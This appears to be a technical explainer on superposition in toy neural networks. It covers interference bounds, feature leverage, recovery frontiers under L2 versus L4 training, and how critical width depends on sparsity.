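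Scale the readout so that a feature with value 1 produces exactly 1 at its own output. As in the earlier argument about squared error, the outputs for the m possible single-feature inputs form an m × m matrix of rank at most d, here with ones on the diagonal and interference everywhere else. In any such matrix, the squared entries add up to at least the square of the diagonal's sum divided by d, which here is m²/d. Subtracting the m ones on the diagonal and dividing by the m(m − 1) other entries gives the floor:

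mean squared interference ≥ (m − d) / (d(m − 1))

For 100 features and 50 neurons, the squared entries must add up to at least 100²/50 = 200. The diagonal accounts for 100, so the 9,900 off-diagonal squares must add up to at least 100 and average at least 1/99, or about 0.0101. If one input is 1 and the rest are 0, the other outputs are typically wrong by about 0.1, even with the best possible code and readout.

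The floor depends much more on the width, d, than on the number of features. Putting 1,000 features on the same 50 neurons raises the floor only to 0.019, and at this width it can never exceed 1/d, or 0.02. With two features per neuron, doubling the width roughly halves the floor.

### Leverage

How close a particular code can get to the floor depends on how it divides the available dimensions among its features. A feature's leverage, h, is its share of those dimensions. If Φ is the d × m matrix whose columns are the directions φᵢ, then

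hᵢ = φᵢᵀ(ΦΦᵀ)⁻¹φᵢ

as long as the directions span all d dimensions. Each leverage is between 0 and 1, and together they add up to d. A feature with leverage 1 has a dimension to itself, and a feature with leverage 0 isn't represented. With 100 features and 50 neurons, the average is ½.

Leverage also determines how cleanly a linear readout can recover a feature. The pseudoinverse of the input weights returns a feature with value 1 as h, and the squared effects of all the features on that output, including its own, also add up to h. Dividing the output by h restores the correct value of 1 and changes the sum of squares to h/h², or 1/h. Removing the feature's own contribution of 1 leaves squared interference of

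1/h − 1

and no other linear readout of the same code can do better.

If every feature has leverage ½, the squared interference in each output is 1. If half the features have leverage 0.9 and the other half 0.1, the figures are 0.11 and 9, averaging 4.56. Interference rises far more in the second group than it falls in the first, because 1/h rises steeply as the leverage h gets small. The leverages have a fixed total, so average interference is lowest when they all equal d/m, and that minimum is the floor. A code's distance from the floor therefore measures only how unequally its features share the dimensions.

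### The codes that L2 and L4 produced

The next table shows each code's lowest possible interference as a multiple of the floor, averaged over networks with two features per neuron and p = 0.01.

| Width | L2-trained | L4-trained | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 18.6 | 1.0006 | 1.0187 |
| 100 | 25.0 | 1.0003 | 1.0099 |
| 200 | 29.9 | 1.0002 | 1.0049 |
| 400 | 32.3 | 1.0001 | 1.0025 |

In a separate set of networks with width 50, leverages ranged from 0.48 to 0.52 under L4 and from 0.009 to 0.994 under L2, the latter as expected for a nearly naive solution. A perfect naive solution would have leverages of exactly 1 and 0 and an infinite ratio to the floor. The L2 ratios are finite because training left small weights on the features it ignored, so their rise from 18.6 to 32.3 is weak evidence that L2 training does worse in wider networks.

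For the same networks, Borobia and colleagues also report the squared error over all outputs, which shows whether L2 training got stuck. At p = 0.01, it was 0.00083 for the L2 networks and 0.00119 for the L4 networks. The naive solution's error is 0.000833, and the lowest error possible for a network with 50 neurons and a linear readout is about 0.000830. So L2 training did about as well as possible, and the L4 solution's error is about 43 per cent higher. This is close to the earlier estimate of nearly 40 per cent, which considered only single active inputs.

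### Random codes also reach the floor

A random code with 50 neurons is within 2 per cent of the floor, and one with 400 is within 0.3 per cent, because random directions share the available dimensions almost equally and the floor requires only equal shares. The table therefore does not show that L4 training finds a nearly perfect code.

A code can be exactly at the floor and still be useless. Suppose each of 50 neurons represents two features with equal weights, so that features 1 and 51 both use only neuron 1. Every feature then has leverage ½, which puts the code at the floor, but no readout can distinguish feature 1 from feature 51.

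Codes from language models lie farther from the floor than random codes do. Borobia and colleagues measured 24 sets of directions found by sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features, and 16 weight matrices from another language model. In all 40, the lowest possible interference was higher than in a random code of the same shape, by up to about 20 per cent. A trained model evidently doesn't need equal leverages to be useful.

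L4 training therefore "reaches the limit" on average interference, but random weights nearly reach it too. This limit is also different from the bounds on how many functions a layer can compute. None of these networks has more than four features per neuron, while the theoretical constructions allow the number of functions per neuron to keep growing with the width.

### The recovery frontier

Borobia and colleagues distinguish good codes from bad ones near the floor using a measure they call the frontier, which is how many inputs can be active before a readout can no longer reliably detect a given feature. The readout is affine, meaning that it compares a weighted sum of the neurons' values with a cutoff. A frontier of 4.49 means that some affine readout gives the right answer for every boolean input with up to four active features, but none does so for every input with up to five. Each feature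 has its own readout, and a network's frontier is the lowest frontier among its features.

Suppose feature 1 points in the same direction as feature 2 but is only a tenth as long. When feature 1 alone is on, any weighted sum is a tenth of its value when feature 2 alone is on, so it lies between that value and the value when nothing is on. No cutoff can separate the middle value from the other two, so the readout fails even with a single active input, and feature 1 has a frontier of 1.

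More generally, a readout must fail if some average of inputs with the feature on produces the same neuron values as some average of inputs with it off. A linear program finds the smallest number of active inputs at which this happens. Borobia and colleagues solved one for every feature of every network in the main comparison, which gave these average frontiers:

| Width | L2-trained | L4-trained | Random | L4 minus random | L4 divided by random |
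|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.00 | 4.49 | 3.16 | 1.33 | 1.42 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 6.02 | 4.43 | 1.59 | 1.36 |
| 200 | 1.01 | 8.04 | 6.24 | 1.80 | 1.29 |
| 400 | 1.07 | 10.51 | 8.91 | 1.60 | 1.18 |

L2 training leaves some features with such short directions that other features can be mistaken for them, much as in the example. Greater width doesn't help, because a linear readout gains almost nothing from sharing under squared error, and the argument for this applies at every width.

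Under L4, doubling the width raises the frontier by about a third. Borobia and colleagues fitted a curve to the three smaller widths and recorded a prediction of 10.79 for width 400 before training those networks. The result was 10.51, 2.6 per cent lower. This suggests that the growth is regular, but it doesn't establish a particular law because, as they acknowledge, a two-parameter curve fitted to three points is a weak test.

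The frontier is set by the worst possible combination of inputs, so a readout can still be right most of the time beyond it. In tests with randomly chosen active inputs, the L4 networks of width 50 identified the full set of active features every time with three active, 84 per cent of the time with four, and 75 per cent with five. These results are only roughly comparable with the frontier because the tests use the networks' own outputs, which come after the ReLU.

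It is unknown how close these frontiers are to the best possible. The paper proves that a code with at least two more features than neurons can't guarantee recovery of every feature when the number of active inputs exceeds half the number of neurons. That limit is 25 active inputs at width 50 and 200 at width 400, far above the 4.49 and 10.51 that training reached. But the proof doesn't show that any code can come near the limit.

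### Does the advantage of training disappear in wide networks?

Training under L4 improves on a random code at every width tested, but the proportional improvement shrinks as width increases because the random code's frontier grows faster, by about 41 per cent with each doubling of width. If both trends continued, they would meet at a width of about 3,000, but Borobia and colleagues don't present this as a prediction because it is far outside the range they tested. They suggest that trained codes may be approaching a real limit, or that 50,000 steps may be too few for the largest networks.

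Another possible cause is the growing number of active inputs, which rises from an average of one at width 50 to eight at width 400. The networks trained with p = 0.02 allow a fairer comparison, which the paper doesn't make:

| Average active inputs | Width | p | L4 frontier | L4 minus random | L4 divided by random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 0.02 | 4.51 | 1.35 | 1.43 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.01 | 6.02 | 1.59 | 1.36 |
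| 8 | 200 | 0.02 | 7.65 | 1.41 | 1.23 |
| 8 | 400 | 0.01 | 10.51 | 1.60 | 1.18 |

When the average number of active inputs is held fixed, doubling the width still reduces the ratio, but the difference between the two frontiers now grows. The fall from 1.80 to 1.60 in the main table may therefore come from the extra active inputs rather than the extra width. This is a reason to doubt that the advantage has peaked, but two pairs of widths are too few to prove that it will keep growing.

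The L4 loss would be a more direct measure of what training contributes. In 30 of the networks, Borobia and colleagues kept random input weights fixed and trained only the readout. Because the frontier depends only on the input weights, these networks' frontiers necessarily stayed close to those of untrained networks. But the paper gives each network's loss only relative to what a pseudoinverse of its own input weights would achieve. These figures don't show how much higher the loss is with random input weights than with trained ones, or therefore how much of the L4 network's performance depends on its learned codewords.

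### Separating the number of features from sparsity

Doubling the number of features without adding neurons lowers the frontier. Going from 200 to 400 features at width 100 lowers it from 6.02 to 4.31, and going from 400 to 800 at width 200 lowers it from 8.04 to 5.62. Random codes lose almost as large a share of their frontiers, falling from 4.43 to 3.40 at width 100 and from 6.24 to 4.72 at width 200. Much of the loss therefore comes from geometry, since packing more directions into the same space creates more ways for other features to resemble a given one. The ratio of the trained frontier to the random one also falls, to 1.27 at width 100 and 1.19 at width 200.

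These comparisons also double the average number of active inputs, because p stays the same. At width 200, raising p to 0.02 with 400 features gives an average of eight active inputs and a frontier of 7.65. Using 800 features at p = 0.01 gives the same average but a frontier of 5.62. So most of the fall from 8.04 to 5.62 comes from the larger number of features rather than the extra active inputs.

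Changing p alone had little effect. With two features per neuron, doubling p left the frontier almost unchanged at width 50 (4.49 and 4.51) and lowered it by about 5 per cent at width 200. In an earlier version of the paper, Borobia and colleagues claimed that training with more active inputs improved the frontier by a third. They withdrew that claim, which came from comparing networks with different numbers of features per neuron.

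### A width sweep with ReLUs at the outputs

Width can determine the kind of solution that training finds under squared error if the outputs have their own ReLUs. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained the storage model from *Toy Models of Superposition* at many widths. This model has output ReLUs with trained biases. It only stores features, so it doesn't test computation in superposition.

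The main experiment used 10,000 equally important features, with an average of 50 active at a time. In narrow networks, training divided the features into two groups, one with directions of ordinary length and one with directions of almost zero length. The first group always contained more features than the network's width, d, so these networks used superposition, but only for some of the features. As the width grew, more features joined the first group until, beyond a critical width, the network represented all of them.

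The critical width depends on whether interference costs more than ignoring features. Let s be the average number of active inputs. Ignoring every feature gives a total squared error proportional to s. Representing them all gives one roughly proportional to s² log(m/s)/d, because more active inputs cause more interference and a wider layer spreads it more thinly. The two are comparable when d is of order

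s log(m/s)

For 50 active inputs out of 10,000, the formula predicts a critical width of about 265 times a constant that depends on how much the inputs vary in strength. In the experiments, the critical width grew with the number of active inputs much as predicted.

Guo and colleagues also gave the features unequal frequencies. The trained network then tended to represent the common features first and needed to be wider before it represented the rarest ones.
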